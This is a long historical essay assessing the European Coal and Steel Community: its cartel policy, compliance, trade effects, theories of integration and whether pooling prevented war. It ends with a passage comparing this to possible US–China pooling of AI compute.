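Coal mines have some reasons to sell together other than to overcharge customers. Suppose that two mines can each produce a million tonnes a year, one at 40 marks a tonne and the other at 55, but customers want only 1.5 million tonnes. If the mines compete, the cheaper one sells everything it can produce, and the more expensive one loses half its sales and probably many of its miners. A joint agency can give each mine orders for 750,000 tonnes. This spreads the lost work across both mines, but the same coal costs 3.75 million marks more to produce.

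The 1960 agreement provided for this kind of sharing, with rules for allocating orders and balancing employment. An agency could also combine grades from different pits, so a customer who needed a particular mixture did not depend on one mine. In June 1958 the High Authority let the three agencies sign long-term contracts with wholesalers, which gave both sides some security.

These arguments are strongest for a temporary slump, because a mine that loses its miners cannot easily get them back when demand returns. They are weaker for a long decline, when sharing orders keeps expensive pits open by taking sales from cheaper ones. They also do not explain why one agency had to cover the whole Ruhr, since a group of a dozen mines could share orders and mix grades too. The High Authority similarly said in 1960 that other forms of organisation were technically possible.

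### Why the cartel survived

Lagrange wrote in 1961 that the High Authority's action against cartels had been "insufficiently vigorous and speedy", and that the delay had let the interested groups consolidate their position. Czierpka (2019), in *The Ruhr's mining industry and its power struggle with the High Authority*, disputes the usual picture of a weak High Authority, arguing that it broke up the Ruhr's traditional sales organisation despite hard resistance from the mines, which had the German government's support. She is right that it took a real stand. After 1956 the mines never regained their single agency while the High Authority existed, and they did not merge until two years after it ceased to exist. But there is little sign that dividing the cartel made Ruhr mines compete for customers, as it was supposed to.

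The High Authority could have refused GEORG in 1953 on much the same grounds it used in 1959 and 1960, so the law was not the main reason for this failure. The Court upheld both refusals of a single agency, and in 1961 it protected Article 65 from the High Authority and the ministers. The exception for joint selling did, however, give the mines something to apply for.

The High Authority made its most important concessions before the coal glut began in 1958. It let GEORG operate for three years and then authorised three agencies with a joint office. Coal's decline explains the settlement of 1963 and the merger of 1969, but politics better explains these earlier concessions. The High Authority was new, depended on the Ruhr's coal, and did not want to disrupt an industry that the German government supported. It also believed that large organisations were efficient, which made compromise easier.

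It became stricter after 1958, when oil was already weakening the cartel and French steelworks could buy plentiful American coking coal if Ruhr coal cost too much.

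## What the Community changed in trade, investment and politics

In steel, as in coal, old practices continued despite the treaty's ban. Governments kept helping their own steelworks, and steelmakers kept agreeing prices with one another. How much this matters depends on whether the Community is judged by its members' compliance with the rules, by its effect on trade and investment, or by how far it drew the six states together politically. Success on one of these measures would not guarantee success on the others, and the Community's record is weakest on compliance.

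### Obedience to the rules

Governments complied most readily where a breach would have been obvious. By spring 1953 they had ended the most flagrant discrimination in freight rates for steel, according to PACE's *Establishment of the common market for steel* (1953), a High Authority report in the records of the Council of Europe's assembly. They also dropped export subsidies and formal rules that taxed or priced foreign steel differently. Alter and Steinberg think these changes were easy because steel firms in the 1950s mainly served their home markets. Kaiser counts the end of dual pricing, in which producers charged foreign buyers more than domestic ones, among the Community's more lasting results.

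Producers continued to receive less visible help. France gave its steelmakers cheap loans with a state guarantee. West Germany relied on special tax credits, favourable credit terms and relaxed regulation. Italy subsidised scrap, invested public money heavily in new works, and kept its exceptions to the rules after the five-year transition ended. Railway rates still gave local producers a hidden advantage. Italy also failed to publish its road haulage rates, which favoured Italian steelmakers, and German producers fought a five-year legal battle over them.

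Alter and Steinberg conclude that member states regularly ignored the rules. The treaty did not prohibit some of the practices they describe, such as the cheap state loans. These loans could distort competition as much as illegal subsidies did, but they are not evidence that governments disobeyed the treaty.

The German miners' bonus clearly breached Community law. The Dutch coal association challenged the subsidy in 1956, and the Court ruled it illegal in 1961. West Germany repealed it in 1964 after years of pressure from the High Authority, so German mines kept their advantage for eight years after the challenge.

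Steel firms, like governments, broke the Community's rules. They kept giving discounts that were not in their price lists, and as late as 1978 and 1979 the Commission fined about twenty firms for breaking price rules. In early 1953, when the export price of ordinary steel had fallen to 84 dollars a tonne, producers agreed to hold it there. Monnet promised to check whether this export cartel was legal, then concluded that the treaty did not seem to rule it out. In 1966 the High Authority tolerated a steel cartel within the Community that Kaiser calls obviously illegal, because France had just ended a boycott of the Council of Ministers and the High Authority did not dare start another quarrel.

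The Court heard 226 coal and steel cases between 1953 and 1963, then only about five or six a year until 1969. Alter and Steinberg suspect that the number fell because the High Authority was no longer making much policy worth contesting, and its behaviour in 1966 supports this explanation. The decline is therefore weak evidence that compliance improved.

### Trade among the six

The opening of the common market in February 1953 removed very few trade barriers. The High Authority's report, written three months later, states that none of the six countries had been charging import duties on coal, iron ore or scrap, except for an Italian duty on coke. This contradicts a caption in CVCE's archive, which describes the first trainload of German coal entering France without paying "the traditional customs duties". Alter and Steinberg are therefore nearly right to call the opening symbolic.

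Steel was different, because customs duties and import quotas were in force until 1 May 1953. The larger countries bought little of one another's steel, so trade had plenty of room to grow. In 1952 imports from other members met 0.2 per cent of France's needs for finished steel and 6.2 per cent of West Germany's, compared with 61.1 per cent of the Netherlands'.

When the Common Assembly reviewed the Community's first five years, Time reported that trade in coal and steel among the six member countries had risen by 93 per cent, while their trade in general had risen by 59 per cent. Coal and steel trade was therefore about 21 per cent larger than if it had grown at the general rate.

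That gap is a poor measure of what the Community added. The starting point was unusually low, since steel exports had fallen in 1952 and many buyers were postponing orders until the common market opened. Steel output then rose by 36 per cent over the five years, which would have increased trade in steel, coke and ore under almost any rules. William Diebold, who studied the same period in detail, found little evidence that the Community had changed the pattern of production or trade. Haas took the growing exchange of coal and steel as evidence that a common market existed. Both could be right, since a common market can exist without having caused the growth.

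Economists now usually approach this problem with a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. If members trade more with each other than the model predicts, the difference is an estimate of the effect of membership. No such estimate seems to exist for the Coal and Steel Community. Poelmans notes in *Changes in the Structure of Coal and Steel Industries under the ECSC* (2012) that most research on the Community has dealt with its origins and politics, and relatively little with its economics.

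An estimate would also depend heavily on the data. Oberhofer and Wang (2025), in *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About EU Membership Trade Effects*, ran one standard gravity model on twelve public data sources with various common restrictions and obtained 586 estimates of how much membership of today's European Union increases trade. The estimates were on average 20 percentage points larger when the data included trade within each country. That difference is about as large as the gap between coal and steel trade and other trade in the 1950s, although the two figures measure different things.

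### Output and investment

Crude steel output in the six countries rose from 39.65 million tonnes in 1953 to 89.89 million in 1967, according to Poelmans's calculations from Community statistics in *The emergence of the 'coastal steelworks'* (2009). Because output was rising almost everywhere, shares of the total are more informative. The table uses Poelmans's figures.

| Share of output | 1952 | 1967 |
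|---|---|---|
| West Germany in Community coal | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| West Germany in Community steel | 44.4% | 40.8% |
| France in Community steel | 26.0% | 21.9% |
| Italy in Community steel | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| Community in world steel | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Britain in world steel | 7.8% | 5.1% |

The Community's steel industry grew at about the same rate as the world's, which doesn't suggest a large boost from the common market. It grew much faster than Britain's, but that comparison favors the members because West Germany was still recovering from wartime destruction and Allied limits in 1952.

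French fears that Germany would dominate the steel market did not come true. Poelmans treats keeping West Germany small as the Community's main aim. West Germany's share of steel output did fall slightly, but the High Authority had little to do with it. Italy had built large works on the coast, where ships could bring in cheap foreign ore and coal, using the public money and protection that the treaty was supposed to phase out.

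The High Authority influenced investment most directly through its loans. Tosolini (2024), in *The borrowing policy of the European Coal and Steel Community*, finds that the Community borrowed as much as 26 billion dollars between 1954 and 1997. This sum is not adjusted for inflation, which makes the later loans look larger. The loans probably made modernisation cheaper, but they did not bring national industries up to a common standard. In 1966 French firms still needed 16.4 hours of work to make a ton of steel, against 12.7 in West Germany and 10.0 in Italy. The French journalist Gilbert Mathieu, whom Alter and Steinberg cite, judged that the High Authority's policies had not affected industrial development.

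### Retraining and housing

The Community gave more definite help to workers who lost their jobs. By March 1960 the High Authority had granted 42.5 million dollars in retraining aid, according to Communauté européenne's *The High Authority has enabled 110 000 workers to be retrained* (1960), an article in the Community's monthly bulletin. The table lists the largest groups, and its last column shows the High Authority's aid per worker.

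| | Workers | High Authority aid | Aid per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| German miners | 54,265 | $16.9 million | $311 |
| Belgian miners | 25,650 | $11.1 million | $433 |
| Italian steelworkers | 13,650 | $9.7 million | $711 |
| French miners | 6,654 | $1.5 million | $225 |
| Italian miners | 5,285 | $2.2 million | $416 |
| German steelworkers | 3,426 | $0.8 million | $234 |

The figure of 110,000 is the number of workers covered by governments' requests for aid, so fewer may have completed retraining. Even so, the programme reached employees of 127 firms, and the bulletin describes it as a new kind of social policy that began with the treaty.

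The High Authority also lent money for workers' homes. In May 1954 it decided to set aside 25 million dollars, a quarter of its first American loan, for miners' housing, and it put another million from its research funds into the subject, according to a report in CVCE's archive. By mid-October builders had started on 500 homes. In 1961 it allocated 15 million dollars from its special reserve to a fourth programme, and Communauté européenne's *The ECSC launches a new housing programme for workers* (1961) promised nearly 57,000 new homes in 1962. That is about 263 dollars a home, so either most of the cost must have been met from other sources or the total included earlier programmes.

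### Haas's theory of spillover

Monnet hoped that common control of one sector would lead to political union. The political scientist Ernst Haas (1958) turned this hope into a theory in *The Uniting of Europe*, with the Community as his case study. He expected firms, unions and workers to turn to the High Authority once it was making the decisions that affected them. Those who benefited would defend it and see their future as tied to its success. Other industries would notice the benefits and demand the same, an effect known as spillover. In time people's loyalties would shift from their national governments to the new institutions. Haas thought the evidence from the first years showed that "political integration is taking place".

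If this was right, later treaties should have covered more of the economy and given European bodies at least as much power. The European Economic Community of 1958 did cover more, but its executive, the Commission, was weaker. The Commission had no equivalent of the levy, and it could not withhold money from a government that broke the treaty, as the High Authority could with the Council's permission. It could only go to the Court, which could declare that the state had failed to fulfil an obligation. Alter and Steinberg point out that governments had several stronger methods of enforcement to choose from and adopted none.

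Integration also did not spread from industry to industry in the way Haas expected. In 1954 France rejected a European army and a political community, and a proposed transport community failed too. Alter and Steinberg list an atomic energy union as another failure, which is misleading because the Six created Euratom alongside the Economic Community.

A defender of Haas could reply that success was supposed to create the demand, and that the Community had not been very successful by 1957. The steel crisis of the 1980s is a fairer test. By then the Commission was managing the industry through compulsory quotas, and European associations of producers and workers had real influence over prices and output. Many observers expected further integration to follow. But in March 1991 the Commission announced that the treaty would expire on schedule. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s and firms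 in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked the Commission to intervene, governments refused.

Alter and Steinberg infer that these firms had always wanted state support, whichever authority provided it. Governments had also moved towards free markets during the 1980s. That may explain the refusal, which would then be weak evidence about anyone's loyalties. Still, Haas's theory does not explain why a change of economic doctrine should so easily outweigh ten years of common management.

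The Coal and Steel Community influenced later treaties more as a model than by prompting demands from industries that envied coal and steel. Negotiators of the Economic Community used the 1951 treaty as a template and adopted its procedure for national courts to ask the Community's Court to interpret European law. The procedure later became very important to the development of the European Union.

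Alter and Steinberg conclude that the Community was "a framework of convenience", which governments used when enough of them wanted to act together, for example in negotiating with the United States over steel exports in the 1960s, and otherwise ignored. They suggest that its weakness may have helped later integration by showing governments that they could control a supranational executive. This is plausible for the early years, when the High Authority tolerated subsidies and discounts, but the refusal of coal quotas in 1959 came too late to have reassured anyone negotiating the Economic Community.

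### Gillingham and Milward

The historian John Gillingham, in *Coal, steel, and the rebirth of Europe, 1945-1955* (1991), called his chapter on the High Authority's first years "The success of a failure". He judged its economic impact "slight" and found that it had neither reformed business practices nor moved economic policy out of national hands. But he credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise the continent, and with leading to a partnership between France and West Germany.

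Gillingham treats the pool as a treaty settlement that ended "the war against Germany". If that is right, much of the political gain came from negotiating and signing the treaty, and a weak High Authority could not undo it. The economic design was probably still necessary to reach agreement on the treaty, since the French parliament seems unlikely to have given up the controls on the Ruhr in return for a body with no powers.

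In a later chapter, *The European Coal and Steel Community: an object lesson?* (1995), Gillingham calls the Community's operation a disappointment and says that the idea that success in one sector triggers success in another has no basis in historical fact. Euratom shows that this second claim is a little too sweeping, but the wider record supports Gillingham's view better than Haas's.

Alan Milward argued that integration had strengthened the state. According to the London Review of Books essay on his book *The European Rescue of the Nation-State*, he thought that neither federalist ideals nor growing economic interdependence had created the Community. In his account, defeat and occupation had shattered every state between the Pyrenees and the North Sea, and governments had to rebuild their authority. They gave up some powers to European institutions where this helped them meet their own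 voters' demands.

The Community's retraining programme made it easier for governments to look after their own workers. Governments applied for the money and matched it, beginning in 1953 with France, which wanted to re-employ about 5,000 miners from its central and southern coalfields. The Community did the same for Belgium, whose neighbours helped to pay for its loss-making pits.

The miners' bonus fits Milward's thesis less neatly, since West Germany had to give up a subsidy it wanted to keep. The thesis can explain this too, because a government might accept occasional rulings against itself so that the court also binds its neighbours. But a theory that explains both obedience and disobedience as national self-interest is hard to disprove.

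An explanation based on bargaining may also leave too little room for shared ideas. According to Kaiser, ordoliberalism, the view that the state should secure competition by law instead of directing industry, gained influence in the Economic Community from the 1960s. *Revisiting Ordoliberal Influence in the Process of Early European Integration* (Roufos, 2025) rejects the common view that this tradition is exclusively German. If politicians in several countries already held such ideas, some common rules may have rested on agreement as well as bargaining.

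The steel quotas of 1980 look more like a bargain. West Germany objected to them on principle, but Alter and Steinberg report that it withdrew its opposition in exchange for a policy of phasing out state aid to steel. German firms stood to gain from this because they received less open aid than many of their competitors.

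## Did pooling make war materially impossible?

Schuman said in *The Declaration of 9 May 1950* (Robert Schuman Foundation, 1950) that pooling would change the fate of regions that had long made munitions and had been their most constant victims. He said that "solidarity in production" would make war between France and Germany materially impossible. The European Union still quotes this claim when explaining its origins. It says the founders were right to expect higher living standards and a more united Europe, but does not say the same about war.

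A war is materially impossible if a government could not fight it even if it wanted to. That claim depends on coal and steel, unlike the claim that war is unthinkable, which means only that nobody wants it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Schuman never set out his reasoning in full, but it seems to run like this:

1. To fight each other, France and Germany would each need national command of coal and steel.
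2. The Community took that command away.
3. A government could not take it back quickly, or without its neighbours noticing.
4. So neither country could prepare for war against the other.

The first premise was a fair lesson from two world wars, which lasted for years and used up shells and vehicles much faster than peacetime stocks could supply them. But a country can win a short war with weapons it already has, as Germany did against France in about six weeks in 1940. A supporter of the plan could answer that Germany had needed years of steel production to build those weapons, so control of steel in the 1930s would have mattered. That argument works for tanks and artillery but not for nuclear weapons, which need very little steel. France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960.

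The second premise is the weakest. The High Authority made rules for firms but did not run them. Governments kept their police and tax officials, and in a shortage each would probably have decided who got its country's share of steel. The treaty's list of products also left out castings and forgings, which are often used to make tank turrets and gun barrels.

Before a war, a government commands its industry largely through subsidies, export bans and preferential prices. The treaty prohibited these within the Community, so a German government could not lawfully reserve Ruhr coke for German furnaces. But the six governments kept giving their steelworks hidden help for years when only jobs and profits were at stake. They would hardly have followed the rules more closely if they thought their countries' survival depended on steel.

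The third premise combines speed with secrecy. A national government could have taken back command of the works very quickly, since they stood on its soil and the police answered to it. The treaty ran for fifty years and had no exit clause, so a seizure would have been illegal, but it could still have been quick.

Dependence on foreign supplies was a more practical obstacle. A French government that seized the Lorraine steelworks would still have needed German coke to run them. German steelmakers had their own coke and bought much of their ore from Sweden. It therefore restrained France more than Germany, the opposite of what French security required.

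The conclusion has its own problem, because both countries did prepare for war in the 1950s, as allies against the Soviet Union, and weapons built to fight one enemy can be used against another. Monnet's staff saw no conflict between pooling and arms production. Three days after the announcement, Acheson (1950) reported in *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* that a senior member of Monnet's group had said the plan would help France make arms efficiently in a common effort if it had to make more.

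### A government orders its steelworks to make arms

If a member government had told its largest steelworks in 1955 to switch a tenth of their output from rails and girders to armour plate and gun steel, total output would have stayed the same. The table follows the treaty text published by CVCE.

| Stage | Power available | Likely time | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Firms' returns. Article 67 also obliged governments to report actions that would noticeably affect competition | Weeks or months | Total output looks normal, and the government may say nothing |
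| Checking | Inspection under Article 47 | A few more weeks | Inspectors can enter the steelworks but not the arms factory |
| Fining a firm that hides figures | Article 47 | Weeks, after a hearing | The firm's own national authorities collect the fine |
| Acting against the government | Article 88 | Weeks if it does not appeal, perhaps a year if it does | Needs a breach of the treaty and the votes of four of the six ministers |

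The estimate of a year comes from the dispute over steel price lists, which was before the Court from January to December 1954. But the High Authority might have had no case at all, because making armour plate did not break the treaty. If the government paid the published price and let the inspectors in, there was nothing to punish. If it subsidised the plate, the High Authority could object to the subsidy, but the government could then start paying the full price and keep buying.

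A modest arms programme might never have shown up in the steel figures. A thousand 45-tonne tanks contain 45,000 tonnes of metal, and even if making them took three times as much steel, that would be 135,000 tonnes, or 1 per cent of West German output in 1951. Preparing for a long war would have been much harder to hide, because it would have needed new plant. The High Authority could require firms to submit their investment plans in advance, so it would probably have learned of a large programme within months.

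The High Authority also had to keep firms' secrets, so an official who found a steelworks selling unusual amounts of plate to an arms maker could not simply tell the French defence ministry. The High Authority could publish general figures, and perhaps someone would have leaked the details, but the treaty set up no procedure for warning governments.

The High Authority had no police of its own and relied on the member states, which had promised in Article 86 to carry out its decisions. If a government defied a decision, the High Authority would have depended on that same government to enforce it. If that government was West Germany's, the American, British and French troops stationed there were best placed to stop it by force, but the High Authority did not command them.

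### Denial, warning, cost and settlement

Pooling might have kept the peace in ways other than denying a government the means of war. It might have given early warning, made a break between France and Germany expensive, or settled the quarrel that could have led to war.

The claim that pooling denied member states the materials for war fails on the evidence above, and it became less plausible as supplies improved. Alter and Steinberg argue that governments created the Community to deal with a shortage that never came. An authority gains little power from rationing coal and steel when states can easily buy them elsewhere.

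Schuman's own thinking was closer to the idea that pooling would give warning of rearmament. Shortly before the announcement he sent Adenauer a private letter, which Adenauer summarises in his memoirs, *Erinnerungen* (1976). Schuman wrote that his purpose was political, not economic. The French feared that Germany would attack once it had recovered, and he could imagine that Germans wanted security too. He wrote that rearmament would show first in rising output of coal, iron and steel. If each country could see these signs in the other, he expected an extraordinary calming effect in France.

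This claim is more modest than the public declaration and much easier to defend, because it does not require the High Authority to stop anybody. Even a few months' warning would have been useful, since rearming on the scale of the 1930s takes years. But the signs would have been hard to read. The Community's steel output more than doubled between 1953 and 1967, mostly because people wanted cars, buildings and machines. A French official looking for German rearmament in those totals would have had a false alarm nearly every year. France also already knew about the new German army, because it had negotiated the army's size.

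A break in trade would have done little economic damage at first, because France and West Germany imported little steel from other members. Losing German coke would have hurt French industry badly, but American coal was becoming an alternative. The potential damage grew after 1958, when the European Economic Community opened markets for nearly everything else. Even then, a government prepared to accept the casualties of a European war would not have called off the war to protect its steel trade. Trade could help prevent war at an earlier stage, by giving exporters on both sides a reason to oppose a government heading towards a confrontation.

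There is a better case that pooling helped provide a peace settlement, which Milward made in *The Reconstruction of Western Europe* (1984). The comprehensive treaty written after the First World War had failed, and there was no general peace treaty with Germany after the Second. Milward argues that western Europe instead got a working settlement out of limited economic agreements. French reconstruction had counted on Ruhr coke and on taking over some of Germany's steel markets. Once the United States and Britain had decided that German industry should recover, France needed another way to protect its plans, and the Schuman Plan provided one. On this view, pooling removed a reason for conflict but did not remove the means of fighting.

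The Saar, a coal district then tied to France, gives this some support. In October 1955 its voters rejected, by about two to one, a statute that would have kept it separate from Germany, and it joined West Germany in 1957. France let it go in exchange for concessions, including a canal on the Moselle. French steelworks could still buy Saar coal under the common rules whichever country the Saar belonged to, so the frontier mattered less than it had in 1919 or 1945. France and West Germany were also allies by then, which must have helped.

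France also kept to the bargain when its steel industry did worse than expected. Acheson reported in a cable that French officials acknowledged that Lorraine's heavy steel industry would tend to predominate under equal conditions, but France's share of Community steel fell. France did not go back to demanding limits on German steel, as it might have if it had accepted German recovery only because it expected to win the competition.

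Milward treated containing Germany as a secondary motive that governments could have satisfied in other ways. The London Review of Books essay on his work argues that it was a French priority well before anyone in Paris agreed on the commercial benefits of integration. Since Britain and the United States would not hold Germany down by force, it argues, France's only coherent choice was to bind Germany into a close alliance. That seems right for 1950, when Monnet was warning his government about German power. But the disagreement is about French motives, and either motive could have produced the same settlement.

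### What German rearmament shows

In May 1950, Acheson's informant predicted that the plan would remove French fear of German aggression and leave France with no reason to oppose German rearmament. But when the United States asked its allies to accept German troops that September, France resisted. France then proposed putting the troops in a common European army so that there would be no separate German army.

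The six governments signed a treaty for this European Defence Community in Paris on 27 May 1952. Oikonomia's *Germany and a United Europe* quotes Adenauer's view that the Defence Community and the Schuman Plan were preliminary steps towards political union. The new treaty's controls on arms went far beyond anything in the coal and steel treaty. Article 107 banned the production, import and export of war materials without a licence from the Community's executive, the Commissariat. The ban covered tanks, artillery, warships, military aircraft and most firearms. Governments would have had to agree on where to put new military explosives plants, and each plant would have had a permanent inspector. At the Commissariat's request, the Court could have fined an offender up to fifty times the value of the goods.

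On 30 August 1954, the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 against proceeding with the European Defence Community treaty. Some deputies objected to giving up the French army, others to West Germany having any soldiers at all. Two months later, the Six and Britain agreed on a looser arrangement called Western European Union, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. The limits below come from *Protocols to the Treaty signed at Brussels on March 17, 1948* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1955).

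| Limit | Whom it bound |
|---|---|
| No manufacture of atomic, biological or chemical weapons on its territory | West Germany |
| No manufacture of long-range missiles, most guided missiles, strategic bombers, warships over 3,000 tons or submarines over 350 tons, unless two-thirds of the Union's Council agreed to a change | West Germany |
| Ceilings on land and air forces under NATO command in peacetime | All seven; for West Germany, 12 divisions and about 1,350 aircraft |
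| Declaration and checking of stocks of tanks, heavy guns, missiles, combat aircraft and other major weapons | All seven, on the mainland of Europe |
| Four divisions and a tactical air force to remain on the continent | Britain |

An Agency for the Control of Armaments checked the figures. It could read budgets, demand access to factories and depots, and carry out inspections at irregular intervals. Under the protocol, its controls applied to finished weapons and certain components, "and not to processes". Its list included tank turret castings but not ordinary steel, so its powers began roughly where the High Authority's ended.

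The Agency's record was mixed. A British minister told Parliament that the Agency's checks in 1958 had found West Germany keeping its promises on chemical and biological weapons (Hansard (1959)). In 1968 another minister said that the Agency was not carrying out controls on atomic weapons (Hansard (1968)), although Euratom had its own inspectors for nuclear materials. In November 1954 an MP had asked what would prevent Germany from raising extra forces under purely national control. Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, pointed to the agreed force levels and to a separate arrangement for police and internal defence (Hansard (1954)). His answer relied on Germany keeping its promise and on its allies noticing if it did not.

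If pooling coal and steel had made war materially impossible, France would not have needed a licence system for artillery or a ceiling on German divisions. Schuman's defenders can say that his plan assumed a disarmed Germany, and that German rearmament became an issue only after the Korean War began weeks later. That excuses him for leaving out arms control, but if the plan relied on Germany being disarmed, steel control was not a substitute for arms control.

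Some of these limits applied only to West Germany, which had volunteered for them. The ban on atomic, biological and chemical weapons lasted, and Germany confirmed it in the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification. So one-sided limits can endure, at least when the country that accepts them gets an army, allies and its sovereignty in return.

### Other explanations for the peace

Many scholars think the peace had little to do with coal and steel. Josef Joffe, who called the United States Europe's "pacifier", argued that American troops protected western European countries from one another as well as from the Soviet Union, so France did not have to arm against Germany. Britain's promise to keep four divisions on the continent served the same purpose. These commitments explain why France could tolerate a German army in 1955. But an alliance with the United States does not guarantee peace between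 its members. Greece and Turkey were both in NATO when they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974.

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, emphasize the Soviet threat. Sebastian Rosato argues in *Europe United* (2011) that no west European state could match Soviet power alone, so they had to combine. They could do so effectively only under a central authority, and France and West Germany agreed to share control of it because they were about equally strong and neither would let the other run it. On this account, power politics produced integration, and France and West Germany stayed at peace because they faced a more powerful common enemy.

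Monnet's memorandum of 3 May 1950 partly supports Rosato. In the summary in Acheson's cable, Monnet begins with the cold war, which he says dominates officials' thinking, and warns that a sudden shock could lead to war. But he presented pooling as a way to escape this frame of mind, not to build up strength against Moscow. Andrew Moravcsik, a political scientist who explains integration mainly by economic interests, has objected that the documents contain too little evidence that governments were trying to balance Soviet power. His objection is strongest for coal and steel, since the High Authority did little to increase anyone's military strength.

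The division of Germany is a simpler explanation for the peace. Before the war Germany had nearly 70 million people. In 1950 West Germany had about 50 million, against France's 42 million. Foreign troops were stationed in West Germany, and it could not have planned a war in the west while Soviet forces stood on its eastern border.

John Mearsheimer, another realist, attributed the peace to nuclear weapons and the balance between two superpowers. In 1990 he predicted that Europe would become more dangerous if the superpowers withdrew. Germany then reunited as a country of about 80 million people, the Soviet Union collapsed, and most American troops went home. France and Germany still did not treat each other as military threats. This is evidence against explanations that rely only on the Soviet threat or a divided Germany. It is weaker evidence against explanations based on nuclear deterrence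 or NATO, because France kept its nuclear weapons and NATO survived.

Supporters of the democratic explanation point out that established democracies have very rarely, if ever, fought wars against each other. Voters who would suffer in a war can remove a government, and elected leaders may trust one another's promises more easily. West Germany was a democracy from 1949. This explanation fits the years after 1990 well, but it does not explain why French politicians were so afraid of a democratic West Germany in 1954. They may have doubted that its democracy would last. Prosperity and equal treatment in the Community probably helped it last, and if so, democracy and pooling were not really rival explanations.

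The dates are a reason not to give the Community too much credit for the peace. It began operating in 1952, but West Germany had no army until 1955, so for the first three years disarmament was enough to rule out a German attack. The peace also continued after the treaty expired in 2002.

### Trade and war in the statistics

Researchers have tried to determine whether economic ties prevent conflict. They usually treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation, then compare trade with the number of militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. They adjust for distance, alliances, relative power and type of government.

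Bruce Russett and John Oneal used this design for the years 1885 to 1992 in *Triangulating Peace* (2001). When trade was one standard deviation more important to both economies, a large difference in practice, the yearly risk of a dispute was roughly two-fifths lower. Katherine Barbieri (1996) looked at 1870 to 1938 and found instead that closely tied countries had more disputes. Countries that trade a lot also have more to quarrel about, which could explain her result.

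Cause and effect are hard to separate, because countries trade less when they expect to fight. In 2004 Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny estimated the effects in both directions together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Hegre, Oneal and Russett replied in 2010 that trade did reduce conflict once the model properly accounted for distance and the size of countries.

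Where researchers find an effect, it can be small. Lee and Pyun (2016), using data for 1950 to 2000, estimated that 10 per cent more trade between two average countries lowered their risk of conflict by about 0.1 per cent of its previous level. Coal and steel trade among the Six was about a fifth larger than it would have been if it had grown at the general rate. Even if all their trade had been a fifth larger, by this estimate their risk of conflict would have fallen by only about 0.2 per cent. France and Germany were not an average pair, so the true figure could be higher.

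A more recent study is closer to Schuman's concern with rearmament. Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020) argue that rivals have less reason to arm when they trade with each other, and more reason when they trade mainly with third countries. They offer suggestive evidence from the years around the end of the Cold War. None of these studies can estimate the effect of a body like the High Authority, because there has been only one.

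The Franco-German record cannot fill that gap. The two countries went to war three times in the 75 years to 1945 (in 1870, 1914 and 1939), a rate of 4 per cent a year. At that constant rate, they would have had a 54 per cent chance of avoiding war during the High Authority's fifteen years and a 13 per cent chance over the treaty's full fifty, so the risk probably did fall. But common institutions, American protection, a shared enemy, nuclear weapons and lasting democracy in both countries all arrived within about fifteen years of each other. With only one pair of countries, there is no way to test whether the peace would have lasted if one of these had been missing.

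Britain and West Germany had also fought two world wars, and they remained at peace for two decades while Britain stayed outside the Community. This is some evidence that pooling was not necessary for peace in western Europe. Pooling may still have made peace easier for France, which shared a land border with Germany, depended on German coke and had far more reason than Britain to fear Germany's recovery.

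## Could rivals pool compute as France and Germany pooled coal and steel?

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI systems. The United States and China have most of it and treat each other as rivals, so they are the natural counterparts to France and Germany. Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI authority modelled on the Coal and Steel Community, so the comparison below is an inference from the two records.

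Writers on AI policy usually use "pooling" to mean several countries paying for a data centre that none of them could afford alone. Pooling compute in Schuman's sense would instead put both rivals' industries under the same rules and authority, while leaving every chip with its present owner.

### What a compute pool would contain

Machines that use extreme ultraviolet light print an AI chip's circuits on a silicon wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Chip factories, above all those of Taiwan's TSMC, turn the wafers into processors designed by Nvidia and other mostly American firms. Packaging plants then mount each processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, treats the advanced wafers, the packaging and the memory as the three critical components.

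Data centre operators wire thousands of chips together and supply them with cooling and electricity. Analysts measure the combined computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 processor. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI compute had passed 15 million of these units by January 2026, and running the chips took over 10 gigawatts of electricity, roughly twice what New York City uses.

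Neither the United States nor China has the factories that make most leading-edge AI chips. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells data on Chinese firms, puts Taiwan's share of production in 2025 at about 90 per cent. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community, by contrast, mined most of the coal and made most of the steel they used. A US-Chinese agreement without Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could cover existing data centres but not the supply of new chips.

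Taiwan would be the hardest to include, because China claims the island. The Six signed their treaty even though France and West Germany disputed the status of the Saar, which was a milder version of this problem. But the Saar produced only about 7 per cent of the Community's coal and steel, so France could give it up without great harm.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch worked this out from customs records and production data.

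Older figures for China's share are higher. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the shares at 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 5 for the European Union, based on data about known large clusters of chips. The clusters in its chart add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of the world total a few months later, so Epoch's newer estimate is probably more reliable. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at a similar 11 per cent, measured by the electrical power its chips need, and assumes that this share will rise to about 15 per cent by 2031.

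| | United States | China | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute added since 2022, by location | 72% | About 10% | About 18% | Epoch AI |
| Known large clusters, 2025 | 75% | 15% | European Union 5% | Abecassis and colleagues |
| Assumed ownership in 2031 | About 69% | 15% | Europe 5%, rest of the world 11% | Europe 2031 |
| Production of leading-edge AI chips, 2025 | 3% | 1% | Taiwan 90%, South Korea 6% | WireScreen |

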